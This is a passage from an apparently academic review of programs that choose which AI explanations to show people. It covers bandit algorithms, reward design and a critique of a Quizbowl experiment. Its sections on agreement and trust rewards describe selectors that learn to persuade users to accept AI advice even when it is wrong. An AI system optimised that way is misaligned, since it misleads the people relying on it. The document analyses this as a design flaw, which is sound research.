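Explanations may work better with newer AI systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This again compares different experiments, and it does not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's advice. The result is a good reason to test written explanations from current models, but weak evidence that they work.

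In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for opposite effects within the 2024 average by recording which of its 74 studies let participants learn the correct answer after each decision. Teams with explanations and this feedback tended to do better than the better of human and AI alone (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). Teams with explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). People may need feedback to learn when an explanation indicates good advice.

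However, only ten studies gave feedback, and none varied it at random. The 2025 preprint of the same paper lists the beer, book and LSAT tasks among those with feedback. Teams did well on those tasks with or without explanations, so the explanations don't account for all of the success in the studies with feedback.

### Telling hidden differences from no effect

Even if every study found an average effect of zero, a selector might still help, because a study's average can combine gains on some cases with losses on others. In the invented example, suppose highlights gave 61% accuracy on the unsure cases instead of 58%. Both displays would then average 76.0%, and an ordinary experiment would find no difference, but a selector could still gain 3.6 points.

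To find out whether the better display varies by case, a designer can assign displays at random for each decision, so that different people judge the same case with different displays. The designer then splits the participants randomly into two halves and, within each half, calculates the difference in accuracy between two displays for each case. If one display beats the other on the same cases in both halves, the difference comes from the cases themselves. If the results in one half don't predict those in the other, the differences between cases are either noise or too small for the experiment to detect.

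The second possibility matters because such differences are hard to detect. When two types of case are equally common, detecting a difference in a display's effect between them takes about four times as many decisions as detecting an average effect of the same size. An experiment just large enough to detect an average effect of 3 points will often miss a 3-point difference between case types.

A selector can't use a real difference between cases unless it can tell the cases apart before choosing what to show. Suppose an explanation adds 4 points when the AI is right and subtracts 21 when it is wrong, and the AI is wrong in 16% of cases, as on the beer and book reviews. The average effect is 0.84 × 4 − 0.16 × 21 = 0. A selector that could always detect when the AI was wrong could show the explanation only when the AI was right, and gain 3.4 points on average.

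A real selector might have to rely on the AI's confidence alone. In the review experiments, the AI was wrong in 28% of cases in the low-confidence half and 4% in the high-confidence half. With those error rates, the explanation would subtract 3 points in the low-confidence half and add 3 in the high-confidence half. Showing it only when confidence was high would gain 1.5 points overall, less than half the gain possible with perfect knowledge. The designer should therefore estimate the gain using only signals available when the program chooses, such as the AI's confidence, features of the case or the user's past decisions.

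## Deciding what can be shown and what counts as success

Before a selector can learn, its designer has to choose its options, which are the displays it can pick from, and its reward, which is the number it learns to maximize. A poor set of options limits what even a perfect selector could gain. With a poor reward, the selector may settle on the wrong display and favor it more strongly as data comes in.

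### Choosing the options

Showing no explanation is worth including as an option, as in the Quizbowl selector, because explanations sometimes make decisions worse. Feng and Boyd-Graber kept the AI's current best guess on screen throughout, so that any difference between configurations would come from the explanations.

A designer could also let the selector hide the AI's answer. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. Their program could give no help, show an explanation without the AI's answer, show both, or offer a button that revealed both. With only an explanation, participants might read that Pilates helps with flexibility and have to work out which plan that favoured.

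Hiding the AI's answers can prevent overreliance, but it makes any improvement in people's decisions harder to interpret. The improvement may come entirely from the selector holding back bad advice, rather than from its choice of explanation. A fair comparison would include a simpler program that has only one explanation and decides when to show the AI's answer.

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a short text. The explanations listed only features to look for and never showed the AI's answer, because people who see an answer may accept it without examining the text.

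If the selector can combine explanations, the number of options grows quickly. Each explanation is either on or off, so n explanations give 2^n configurations: 4 for two explanations, 32 for five and 512 for nine. X-Selector, the program in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024), had nine explanations for each day of a stock-trading game, consisting of three heatmaps and six written sentences. Some combinations make no sense. The Quizbowl system had five switches, but it couldn't highlight words in similar training questions while those questions were hidden. Removing such combinations cut the 32 configurations to 20. If the order of the explanations matters too, five of them give 326 sequences.

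Each added configuration needs its own data. If people are right about 75% of the time, the margin of error on their accuracy with one configuration is still about 4 percentage points either way after 400 decisions. Giving every configuration 400 decisions takes 8,000 decisions for 20 configurations and 204,800 for 512. Both totals double if the selector has to learn separately for cases where the AI is confident and cases where it is unsure. A bandit algorithm has to try every configuration at first, but it needs fewer decisions overall because it stops trying the ones that do badly.

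Extra options also increase how much we overestimate the one that looks best. If all the configurations worked equally well, the best-looking of 20 would appear about 4 points better than it really is, and the best-looking of 512 would appear 6 to 7 points better.

A statistical model can reduce the amount of data needed by using results from each configuration to estimate the effects of others. If each explanation has the same effect whatever else is on the screen, the model has to estimate nine effects instead of one for each of the 512 configurations. But explanations can change each other's effects, as the heatmaps and written explanations did in the chest X-ray study. Accounting for every pair adds 36 effects, and the model still misses interactions among three or more explanations.

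The designer can also drop options in advance. Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, asked three doctors which information about an AI model would be useful and left out whatever they thought unlikely to increase trust. They acknowledge that this may have introduced bias. A pilot without explanations gives a firmer basis for deciding what to drop.

### Possible rewards

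A selector can't improve until it receives the reward, so the reward should ideally arrive soon after the decision. But the fastest rewards don't measure whether the decision was good.

| Reward | What someone must observe | How soon | What a selector learns if it maximises this alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | The decision and the right answer | When the truth is known, from seconds to years later | To get today's decisions right, even if users learn nothing |
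| Correct and early decisions | The decision, its timing and the right answer | When the truth is known | To favour displays that people can use quickly |
| Agreement with the AI | The decision and the AI's answer | At once | To persuade people, whether the AI is right or wrong |
| Stated trust or preference | A rating | At once, if people give one | To show what people like or find convincing |
| Ability to predict the AI | People's guesses about the AI's answers | At once, but only with extra questions | To teach people how the AI behaves |
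| Later unaided skill | Answers to test questions without AI help | After a delay | To make people practise, even if they make more mistakes now |

Missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than a false alarm, but counting correct decisions, the obvious measure of success, treats all mistakes as equal. A designer can instead score each combination of decision and truth, as in the biopsy example. When nobody can settle on the scores, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value of an explanation's information under a range of scores.

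Feng and Boyd-Graber rewarded answers that were both correct and early, because Quizbowl players race each other. Such a reward has to set how much accuracy a second is worth. If a second is worth 0.2 points of accuracy, a display that takes 20 seconds longer to read has to raise accuracy by at least 4 points to be worth showing. The rate for Quizbowl can come from records of past games, but in a hospital someone has to choose it. If they value speed too highly, the selector will favour displays that people barely read.

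### Agreement with the AI

Agreement with the AI is a convenient reward because the program can measure it even when nobody knows the right answer. X-Selector chooses explanations that should bring people closer to the AI's preferred trade. *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) describes Ardent, a selector that learns which explanations lead a person to accept the AI's answer.

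The trouble is that accepting wrong advice counts as a success too. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 80 of them. One display argues for the AI's answer, and the other gives reasons for and against it:

| Display | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for the AI's answer | 76 | 16 | 92 | 80 |
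| Reasons for and against | 72 | 8 | 80 | 84 |

A selector that maximises agreement would choose the argument, and people would make four more mistakes per 100 cases than with the other display. More data would only make the selector choose the argument more consistently.

With a more accurate AI, the two rewards can lead to the same display. If the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice stayed unchanged, the argument would also produce more correct decisions once the AI was right more than about 89% of the time. To find that threshold, a designer has to measure how often people accept wrong advice, which requires some cases with known answers.

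### Trust and preference

Lahav and colleagues used stated trust as the reward in an early selector. A neural network predicted whether patients with heart failure would die within a year, and 14 doctors rated their trust in it from 1 to 5 after seeing a sequence of information about it. A bandit chose among eight sequences for general information and six for individual patients. The eight general sequences all described the network's data and accuracy, but differed in whether they added the training method, a set of simple linear models or a set of small decision trees.

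Doctors gave the longest general sequence lower trust ratings than shorter ones. Lahav and colleagues also asked 30 computer scientists to predict how doctors would react. The computer scientists expected doctors to trust the sequence with everything except the training method most, but doctors rated four others higher. Designers who drop options on a hunch could therefore drop ones that users would trust more, although 14 doctors are too few to rank eight sequences reliably.

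Nobody made a treatment decision in this study, so the ratings don't show whether doctors trusted the right predictions. Trust seemed to rise considerably when doctors could change a patient's details and see how the risk score responded. It rose only slightly when they learned whether the patient had survived, which showed whether the prediction was any good. A selector that maximises trust would therefore favour the interactive tool, whether or not it helped doctors notice errors.

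In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether trust and preference predict good decisions. Participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

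Of the 65 people who saw both types, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% trusted the AI more with them. But when the AI was wrong, they made the right decision 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% of the time with the similar meals. When the AI was right, the figures were 81% and 78%, not a significant difference. Repeating the experiment gave the same main results.

A selector that maximises preference would have chosen the display that made people worse at catching errors. Overall accuracy would have been only slightly lower, though. It works out at about 73% for the ingredient lists and 74% for the similar meals, and the difference was not significant. Choosing by preference does most harm where the AI is often wrong or its errors have serious consequences.

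### Predicting what the AI will say

Other researchers have rewarded explanations for helping people predict the AI's answers. In *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (Yeung, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), an AI sorted images of two similar Japanese characters, which participants knew only as "moon" and "sun". Each of the program's eight explanations used either heatmaps or typical examples to cover one of four kinds of case (the AI's right or wrong answers for each character). After each of five explanations, participants predicted the AI's answers for the same 12 images. The AI was wrong on six of them, so participants couldn't predict all its answers just by recognising the characters.

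Yeung and colleagues framed choosing explanations as a learning problem, but their selector followed rules written by hand. It showed an explanation for the kind of case the person had just predicted worst, and one version also picked the type of explanation the person had found more satisfying. Three experiments with 488 participants, some of whom didn't finish, compared these rules with random choice. Choosing by rule made little difference when only heatmaps were available. Average scores were higher than with random choice when the selector used typical examples, alone or with heatmaps, but results varied so much between people that the advantage is uncertain.

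Someone who can predict an AI's answers perfectly may still not know when they are wrong. In most decisions the AI's answer is already on the screen, so there is nothing to predict. In a second experiment with the same kinds of meal explanations, Buçinca and colleagues showed 183 people the true fat content and asked them to predict the AI's answer. Participants were right 64% of the time with either type, so selecting explanations to maximise this score would not have favoured either one, even though the two types had different effects on real decisions when the AI was wrong. Preferences also reversed, with 62% now favouring the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that predicting the AI forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making a decision can ignore them.

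Shu and colleagues compared several rewards for training a language model to write explanations for the task of spotting AI-written text. One version's reward was the estimated chance that a person would decide correctly after reading the explanation. Another version learned from an AI judge's preferences between explanations, and a third from whether the model's own answer was correct. People who read the first version's explanations were right 63.7% of the time, 8 to 12 percentage points more than with the alternatives. This supports rewarding explanations directly for how well people decide after reading them. The experiment provides little evidence about rewarding what people prefer, because the preferences came from an AI.

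### Skill without the AI

A program that helps people today may leave them no better at the task tomorrow. In the exercise study, Buçinca and colleagues included later skill in the reward:

reward = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d

Here p is 1 if the participant's current answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The value of d is 1 if the participant later answers a test question on the same topic correctly without help, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much this later skill counts.

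Suppose that showing the AI's answer with an explanation leads to 85% accuracy now and 60% on the later test, while showing the explanation alone leads to 78% and 66%. Including the answer gains 7 points of current accuracy but loses 6 points of later accuracy. If the reward weights later accuracy by λ and current accuracy by 1 − λ, the selector should show the answer when λ is below 7/13, or about 0.54, and hold it back when λ is higher. A hospital might choose a high λ for training cases and a λ of 0 for real patients.

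Skill is harder to measure than accuracy. In Buçinca and colleagues' data collection, participants made 12 assisted decisions and then answered three test questions, one for each topic. The program assigned each test result to all the earlier decisions on that topic. This was possible because it learned from stored records. But a person may answer a single question correctly by luck or from prior knowledge.

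The two goals still led to different choices. To maximise accuracy, the program tended to give no help when the AI was wrong and to show both the answer and the explanation when the AI was right. It could do this only because the researchers had given it information about which answers were wrong. To maximise skill among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, it used these two options less often and showed the explanation alone or the button more often.

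### When the right answer comes late or never

For the heart failure model, a selector that learned from whether predictions were correct would have to wait a year for each result. A clinic that makes 20 predictions every working day would make about 5,000 before the first result came in. The program can store each case, display and decision, but it can't use a case to update the selector until that case's result is known.

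An expert's judgment can be available sooner. In the exercise study, the correct plan was the one a specialist in exercise science had chosen. This works if the expert is clearly better than the users, but a selector trained this way will also steer people toward the expert's mistakes.

Another solution is to train on old cases with known answers. Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers about texts whose origin they knew. From these they built a user model, which predicts what a person will decide given a case and an explanation. During training, the language model wrote eight explanations for each new text, and the user model estimated q, the chance that a person would decide correctly with each. The reward was:

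reward = 1 + log q, but never lower than −5

With natural logarithms, the reward is 0.89 if q is 90%, 0.31 if it is 50% and −1.30 if it is 10%. The penalty for an explanation that would mislead most people is therefore much larger than the reward for a good one. Once trained, the program doesn't need the right answers for new cases.

Its success depends on the user model, which correctly predicted 71% of decisions about texts it hadn't seen. The task is noisy, so 71% is better than it sounds, but the volunteers' results imply that always predicting the answer "written by a person" would have been right about 60% of the time. New cases may also differ from old ones. GPT-5.4 wrote all the artificial texts, and the features that identify its writing might not identify another model's.

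The problem is worse when the decision determines whether anyone learns the truth. In the biopsy example, a doctor who doesn't order a biopsy never learns whether the patient had the disease. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have it. With one display, doctors order 10 biopsies and find 9 cases. With another, they order 30 and find 18. The first display misses 11 sick patients and the second misses 2, but the first looks better if we count only biopsy results, because 90% of its biopsies find the disease, compared with 60% for the second.

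Under Guo and colleagues' scoring, with 1 point for each case that a biopsy finds, the display that scores higher depends on the fixed score for not ordering a biopsy. At 0.5, the first display scores slightly higher, with 9 + 90 × 0.5 = 54 against 18 + 70 × 0.5 = 53. At 0.2, the second scores higher, with 32 against 27.

It would be better to follow up some of the patients who had no biopsy. If the hospital checks a random tenth of them, each missed case it finds represents about ten. This method needs many patients, because a tenth of the first group in the example would contain only about one missed case.

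## Learning the choice while people work, in the Quizbowl experiment

After a designer sets the options and the reward, the selector still has to learn which option works best in which situation. Feng and Boyd-Graber's selector learned this during games of Quizbowl, making a new choice for every question. This is probably the most direct test so far of choosing whole explanations case by case.

### Contextual bandits and exploration

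"One-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines learns only about the ones they play, and a bandit algorithm has the same problem. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, used one to choose which news story to feature for each visitor to Yahoo's front page. The program repeats three steps:

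1. It reads the current situation as a list of numbers, called features, which describe the visitor and the available stories.
2. It picks one story and observes the reward, which is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not.
3. It uses this result to improve its later picks.

Like the gambler, a selector that shows highlights for a question can't observe how the player would have done with a list of alternatives.

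This makes it risky to keep picking whatever has worked best so far. Suppose people answer correctly 80% of the time with highlights and 70% with alternatives. If the first person who sees highlights is wrong and the first who sees alternatives is right, the average is 0 for highlights and 1 for alternatives. A program that always picks the higher average will then show alternatives forever, because the average for highlights can't rise unless someone sees them again.

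The program therefore needs to explore, which means trying options whose value is uncertain to learn about them. The simplest method picks an option at random in a small share of cases, say 10%, and the best option so far in the rest. But its random picks include unpromising options as often as promising ones. Upper confidence bound methods instead add a bonus to each option's estimated value and pick the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as evidence about the option accumulates.

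### How LinUCB picks an option

Feng and Boyd-Graber used LinUCB, a method of this kind that Li and colleagues introduced for news stories. It assumes that the average reward from each option a is a weighted sum of the features x:

expected reward = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … = θ · x

Each option has its own weights θ, so the best option can change with the situation. Suppose there are two features, a constant 1 and the AI's confidence, with weights of 0.10 and 0.40 for highlights and 0.25 and 0.05 for alternatives. When confidence is 0.5, the expected reward is 0.30 for highlights and 0.275 for alternatives, so the program should show highlights. When confidence is 0.2, the expected reward is 0.18 for highlights and 0.26 for alternatives, so it should show alternatives.

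In practice it has to estimate the weights from earlier trials. LinUCB does this with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights close to zero until there is enough data to move them. For each option, the program stores a matrix A and a list b:

A = I + sum of x xᵀ over the option's earlier trials

b = sum of (reward × x) over the same trials

estimated weights θ̂ = A⁻¹b

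Here I is the identity matrix, A records the situations in which people saw the option, and b records how well it did in them. The program then gives every option a score:

score = θ̂ · x + α √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The first part is the estimated reward, and the second is the uncertainty bonus, which is large when the program has rarely tried the option in situations like this one. For example, an option that people have seen 50 times, but only when the AI was confident, still gets a large bonus when the AI is unsure. The number α sets how much the bonus counts.

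The program shows the option with the highest score, observes the reward r, and updates only that option by adding x xᵀ to its A and r × x to its b.

The arithmetic is simple when the only feature is a constant 1, because A is then just 1 plus the number of times people have seen the option:

| | Times shown | Total reward | Estimated reward | Score if α = 1 | Score if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
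| Option A | 9 | 3.0 | 3.0 / 10 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 1/√10 = 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Option B | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 / 4 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 1/√4 = 0.70 | 0.35 |

The extra 1 in each count works like an imaginary earlier trial with no reward. With α = 1, the program shows option B even though A has done better so far, because it has so little data on B. With α = 0.3, it shows A.

Suppose it tries B and the player gets the question wrong. B now has an estimated reward of 0.8 / 5 = 0.16 and a bonus of 1/√5 = 0.45, so its score falls to 0.61 and it tries A next. If the trial had earned a reward of 0.3 instead, B would have scored 0.67 and stayed ahead of A.

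Li and colleagues give a formula for α that makes the score a true upper limit with a chosen probability. For a probability of 95%, α is about 2.4, but they note that a smaller value may yield more reward in practice. On more than 33 million recorded events from Yahoo's front page, far more data than a Quizbowl player provides, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored the features.

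### Quizbowl and an earlier ranking of explanations

In Quizbowl, players hear or read a question one word at a time, and the clues go from obscure to easy. In an example from *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019), a question about *The Magic Flute* opens with a fact about the part the librettist played at the premiere and ends by asking for the Mozart opera named after an enchanted woodwind instrument. Anyone who thinks they know the answer can buzz, which stops the question. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one usually loses 5, and nobody gets a second try. Players therefore have to judge what the answer is and whether they can risk waiting for another clue.

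Feng and Boyd-Graber chose Quizbowl because success is easy to define, questions and players vary widely, and competition gives players a reason to use the AI's help. People and computers also tend to be good at different clues. A computer can recognise any quotation it has stored, while people are better at wordplay.

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, had already used the game to compare types of explanation. Their AI system searched Wikipedia and past questions for the text most similar to the current question, and took its guess from there. Players could see the top ten guesses, the passages behind the top guess (called "evidence"), and highlights on the most important words. The program switched each of the three on or off at random for every question, so each player saw a mixture of the eight combinations. This let the researchers compare each player's results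 across different displays, which was useful because players differ greatly in skill.

The analysis excluded people who answered very few questions, leaving 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices. A regression separated the effect of each display from the player's skill and the question's difficulty. Experts benefited most from highlights, and novices from evidence. Seeing both together gave experts an extra benefit, but not novices. For novices, guesses and evidence together helped less than their separate effects would suggest, perhaps because there was too much to read.

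On a question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, all three experts who saw the evidence answered correctly before the halfway point. Without it, the earliest correct answer came 72% of the way through. But novices often trusted the AI too much. With explanations, they buzzed about as early as the experts but were less accurate.

The best display seemed to depend on the player, and Feng and Boyd-Graber suggested that a learning program could adjust the interface automatically. They tried this in a 2022 experiment.

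### What the selector could show

In the new experiment, players always saw the AI's current best guess, which the program updated every four words. The guesser used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Feng and Boyd-Graber describe the guesser's accuracy as similar to the experts'. In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, a BERT guesser was right about 9% of the time after the first sentence and just under half the time at the end of the question.

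The selector had five switches:

- Alternatives listed the AI's top five guesses with its confidence in each.
- Evidence showed the four training questions most similar to the current one.
- Question highlights marked the words that most influenced the guess.
- Evidence highlights marked the same words in the training questions.
- Autopilot coloured the AI's guess red to recommend buzzing and grey to recommend waiting.

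Autopilot, which was new, recommended buzzing whenever the AI's confidence in its top guess exceeded its confidence in the second by more than 0.05. For example, if the two confidences were 0.30 and 0.22, the guess would turn red to recommend buzzing. Autopilot gave no reason, so it was more like advice than an explanation.

Each of the 20 possible configurations used one of five arrangements of evidence and highlights, with alternatives either on or off and Autopilot either on or off. The selector picked a configuration at the start of each question and kept it until the end, although the content changed as new clues appeared.

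To make its choice, the selector relied on a user model, which predicted how well a given player would do on a given question with each configuration. The model used BERT's numerical representation of the question and 14 other features:

- Six described the AI's top guesses, including its confidence, the gap between guesses and whether their order had changed.
- Four described the player, through their accuracy, their usual buzzing point, their average score and how far they fell short of perfect timing.
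- Four described the highlights, such as the share of words marked.

The features of the AI's guesses change throughout a question, but the selector had to choose before the player saw any clues. If it used the AI's confidence at that point, it relied on a guesser that is nearly always wrong that early in a question. Feng and Boyd-Graber don't say when the program calculated these features.

An earlier draft by Feng and Boyd-Graber says that the user model's parameters stayed fixed during play, so new information about a player entered only through the features, as the player's accuracy or timing changed. Neither version describes the data behind the user model, how LinUCB used its predictions, or the value of α, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess these details. The draft also mentions a comparison of several bandit algorithms but gives no results.

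### Expected wins as the reward

The reward was expected wins, a score for each question that estimates the chance of beating an average opponent. Rodriguez and colleagues calculated it from records of past games, using the share of players who had already answered correctly by each point in a question. A correct answer was worth more when fewer players had done so. It counted for 0.3 halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end.

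With this score, Feng and Boyd-Graber can measure speed and accuracy together without having every pair of players compete. Timing affects the score a lot. In a test by Rodriguez and colleagues with a different guesser, a program that buzzed once its confidence passed a fixed level buzzed much too early and earned 0.013 expected wins per question. A learned rule with the same guesser earned 0.302, and perfect timing would have earned 0.502.

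Expected wins has a weakness as a reward, though, because it gives wrong answers zero rather than a negative score. Suppose a player is certain to know the answer by the end of the question but has only a 25% chance of being right halfway through. Waiting earns 0.05 expected wins. Buzzing halfway earns more, 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 on average, even though it loses an average of 1.25 game points.

A selector that maximises expected wins could therefore favour displays that encourage reckless guesses. Rodriguez and colleagues themselves found that the score gives too much credit for early buzzes on the most frequently played questions. Novices in the 2018 study also buzzed too early when they had explanations. Knowing the players' accuracy and game points would help, but Feng and Boyd-Graber report only expected wins.

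### The two experiments

Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited 20 crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each crowdworker played alone and answered 60 questions in random order. Feng and Boyd-Graber also recruited 20 experts from online trivia forums, who played against each other on 144 newly written questions in six rounds. The experts started in three rooms, grouped by self-rated skill. After each round, the top fifth of each room moved up and the bottom fifth moved down.

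Players had one of several kinds of help, and a version with no human player served as a further comparison. The results were as follows:

| Condition | What the player saw besides the AI's guess | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | The selector's choice for each question | Best of the human-AI teams | Best of all |
| Everything | All the explanations, every time | Slightly below Selective | Below Selective |
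| Random | A random configuration for each question | Below Selective | Below Selective |
| Autopilot | Only the advice to buzz or wait | Below AI-only | Below AI-only |
| None | Nothing | Far below AI-only | Not tested |
| AI-only | No human player, with Autopilot deciding when to buzz | About equal to Selective | Below Selective |

Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that selective explanations improve both groups' performance. They plot the scores as curves that rise over the session but don't give final totals in the text.

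Experts teamed with the selector did better than the AI alone, so some of their success must have come from the players themselves. Crowdworkers only matched the AI, which they could have done by buzzing whenever Autopilot recommended it and giving its guess.

Feng and Boyd-Graber argue that players weren't just obeying the AI. Players who saw only Autopilot's advice did worse than the AI alone, so they can't have followed it exactly. But this doesn't show how crowdworkers with the selector behaved. The other explanations may have made them more willing to accept the AI's guesses, including the wrong ones. The researchers could have checked this by reporting how often players in each condition followed right and wrong advice.

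### What the selector showed most often

By the end of the experts' games, the selector was showing question highlights most often, then evidence, then alternatives, rather than always showing all three. Highlights had also helped experts most in the 2018 study, followed by evidence and then alternatives, although that study used a different guesser. The agreement is encouraging, but a random ordering of the three would match one time in six.

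Some of the pattern also comes from the list of configurations. Evidence appears in three of the five, so a random choice would show it on 60% of questions and alternatives on 50%. The frequencies are therefore informative only when compared with the Random condition. Feng and Boyd-Graber made that comparison and found a much clearer preference with the selector, but they don't give the size of the difference.

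This order took about 60 questions to emerge. Before that, the selector showed alternatives most often, possibly because a short list of guesses is easier to understand than the other displays. Feng and Boyd-Graber think players gradually got used to highlights and evidence while the selector learned more about them.

If so, the players were changing in a way that LinUCB doesn't allow for. The features can vary over time, but it assumes that the weights linking them to the reward stay the same, so a player's early failures with an unfamiliar display count as much as later successes. The features for accuracy and average score may partly correct for this, since they rise as a player improves.

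The crowdworkers answered only 60 questions each, so their sessions ended at about the point where the experts' selector had settled. That may be why the selector gave them so little advantage over showing everything, or the true advantage may be small.

### Whether the selector caused the difference

The experiment had very few players in each condition. If Feng and Boyd-Graber divided them evenly, there were four crowdworkers in each of five conditions and five experts in each of four. They don't report the actual numbers, and they give no significance tests or error bars.

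A few strong players could therefore account for a group's lead. Suppose experts' average scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 expected wins per question. Two groups of five with identical displays would then typically differ by about 0.1 × √(2/5) = 0.06 per question, or 9 expected wins over the session. The selector's group would need to lead by about twice that for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The 2018 study avoided this problem by showing every player a mixture of displays.

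Feng and Boyd-Graber point out that the gap between the selector and Everything grew during the session, as we would expect if the selector was learning. But the gap could also grow without learning, because their curves show cumulative scores. A constant lead of 0.05 per question would add up to 3 after 60 questions and 7.2 after 144. A group of slightly better players would produce the same widening gap. A lead per question that was larger late in the session than at the start would be evidence of learning.

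Even that could partly reflect practice. In the later trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran, teams' error rate fell from 28% to 18% as they played, although no program was choosing their explanations. If people get used to some displays faster than others, the gap between conditions can change even if the selector learns nothing.

The displays are also harder to compare for the experts, because they competed against each other. When one player buzzes first and answers correctly, the others in the room cannot score on that question. A display that makes its users faster can therefore lower the scores of players with other displays, exaggerating the difference between the displays. Opponents also varied in strength, because players changed rooms according to their results.

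The experts had no condition without explanations, because Feng and Boyd-Graber had advertised an interface with explanations and didn't want to disappoint people playing for fun. They argue that the 2018 study had already compared playing with and without explanations. But in that study, players without explanations didn't see the AI's guess either, whereas in 2022 everyone saw it. We therefore don't know whether any of the explanations helped experts more than the guess alone.

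### Whether choosing case by case was necessary

Even if the selector did beat Everything, one fixed configuration might have done just as well. Feng and Boyd-Graber tested three of the 20 configurations as fixed explanations with crowdworkers and two with experts. They treated Everything as the strongest of these because, by their account, it had improved accuracy most in the 2018 study. But the 2018 display had no Autopilot and used a different AI system.

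This could be misleading. For example, if players earn 0.30 per question with everything on the screen and 0.36 with only question highlights and evidence, a selector that gradually learns this might average 0.34, including its early mistakes. It would beat Everything, but players would have done better with only highlights and evidence from the start.

The selector's behaviour fits this account quite well, since it ended up with a general ranking of explanations. Feng and Boyd-Graber don't report how often it made different choices for different questions or players. The Random condition suggests that constant variety was not enough to help, but it is also inconclusive, because a selector could beat it just by avoiding the worst configurations. A fair test would also compare the selector with the best fixed explanation.

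There was also little data for learning anything more specific. If the questions were spread evenly, each of the 20 configurations would get three trials from 60 questions, or about seven from 144. If scores vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error on an average of three is about ±0.23, which is most of the value of a correct answer halfway through a question.

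The theory supports this. For K options and d features, Li and colleagues show that the total reward LinUCB loses by not always picking the best option grows roughly as √(KdT) over T decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The average loss per decision is then √(Kd/T). With 20 options and the 14 features other than BERT's, this is 0.1 after 28,000 decisions but 1.4 after 144. A loss of 1.4 is more than a player can earn on a question, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful at that point. However, it describes the worst case, and real learning can be much faster.

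The selector may also have needed less data than these figures suggest, if its user model applied results from one configuration to others. Alternatives are on in half the configurations, so 60 evenly spread questions would include about 30 with them and 30 without. With the same standard deviation, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.10. That is precise enough to detect a large overall effect, but not to work out which players or questions the effect depends on. If the user model had already learned from other players' games, it could have started with good estimates of what worked. Without details of the user model's training, we can't tell how much the selector learned during play.

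### Limits of the experiment and what came after

Feng and Boyd-Graber tested only one task, and say that adapting the experiment to another would be difficult. They also wanted to train a single selector on both experts and crowdworkers, to see whether it learned to treat them differently. They couldn't, because Quizbowl is too hard for crowdworkers without help, and competing against experts would have made it harder still. The selector also had no information about several things that might matter, such as what players believed about the AI or how much control they felt they had.

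As another compromise, the selector kept the same configuration for a whole question, because switching halfway would have given it more choices to learn about. A player might do best with alternatives early on, when many answers are possible, and highlights later. To limit the choices further, the researchers also fixed details such as how strongly a word had to influence the guess before the program highlighted it.

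Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment. Other selectors, including Chan and colleagues' Ardent, also learn during use, but Ardent's reward is agreement with the AI. Gor and colleagues ran tournaments using a form of Quizbowl with newer AI systems, but without a selector.

The balance between people and AI has changed since 2022. *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026), a University of Maryland article on this research, reports that the AI system answers 70% of a recent set of questions correctly, compared with about 55% for people. Experts may now be in the same position as the 2022 crowdworkers, working with an AI that would often do better alone.

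A new selector would also need different information. Several of the original features describe the AI's confidence, but when people and AI disagreed in Gor and colleagues' tournaments, that confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. Coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI's answer was correct, but the players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or closely resembled the question.

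## Learning the choice for one person from few decisions

The Quizbowl selector had only 60 to 144 questions to learn about its players, and most programs would get no more than that with a new user. Pilot tests in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that people could reasonably judge about 100 images or answer 60 exam questions in a session of 20 to 40 minutes. A selector for a new person therefore starts with no data and has to become useful within an hour.

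Bhatt and colleagues built a program called Modiste to learn the choice for one person from few decisions. It learns which cases the person gets wrong with each kind of help. Chan and colleagues' Ardent has a similar aim, but it learns which explanations change the person's mind.

### How Modiste chooses

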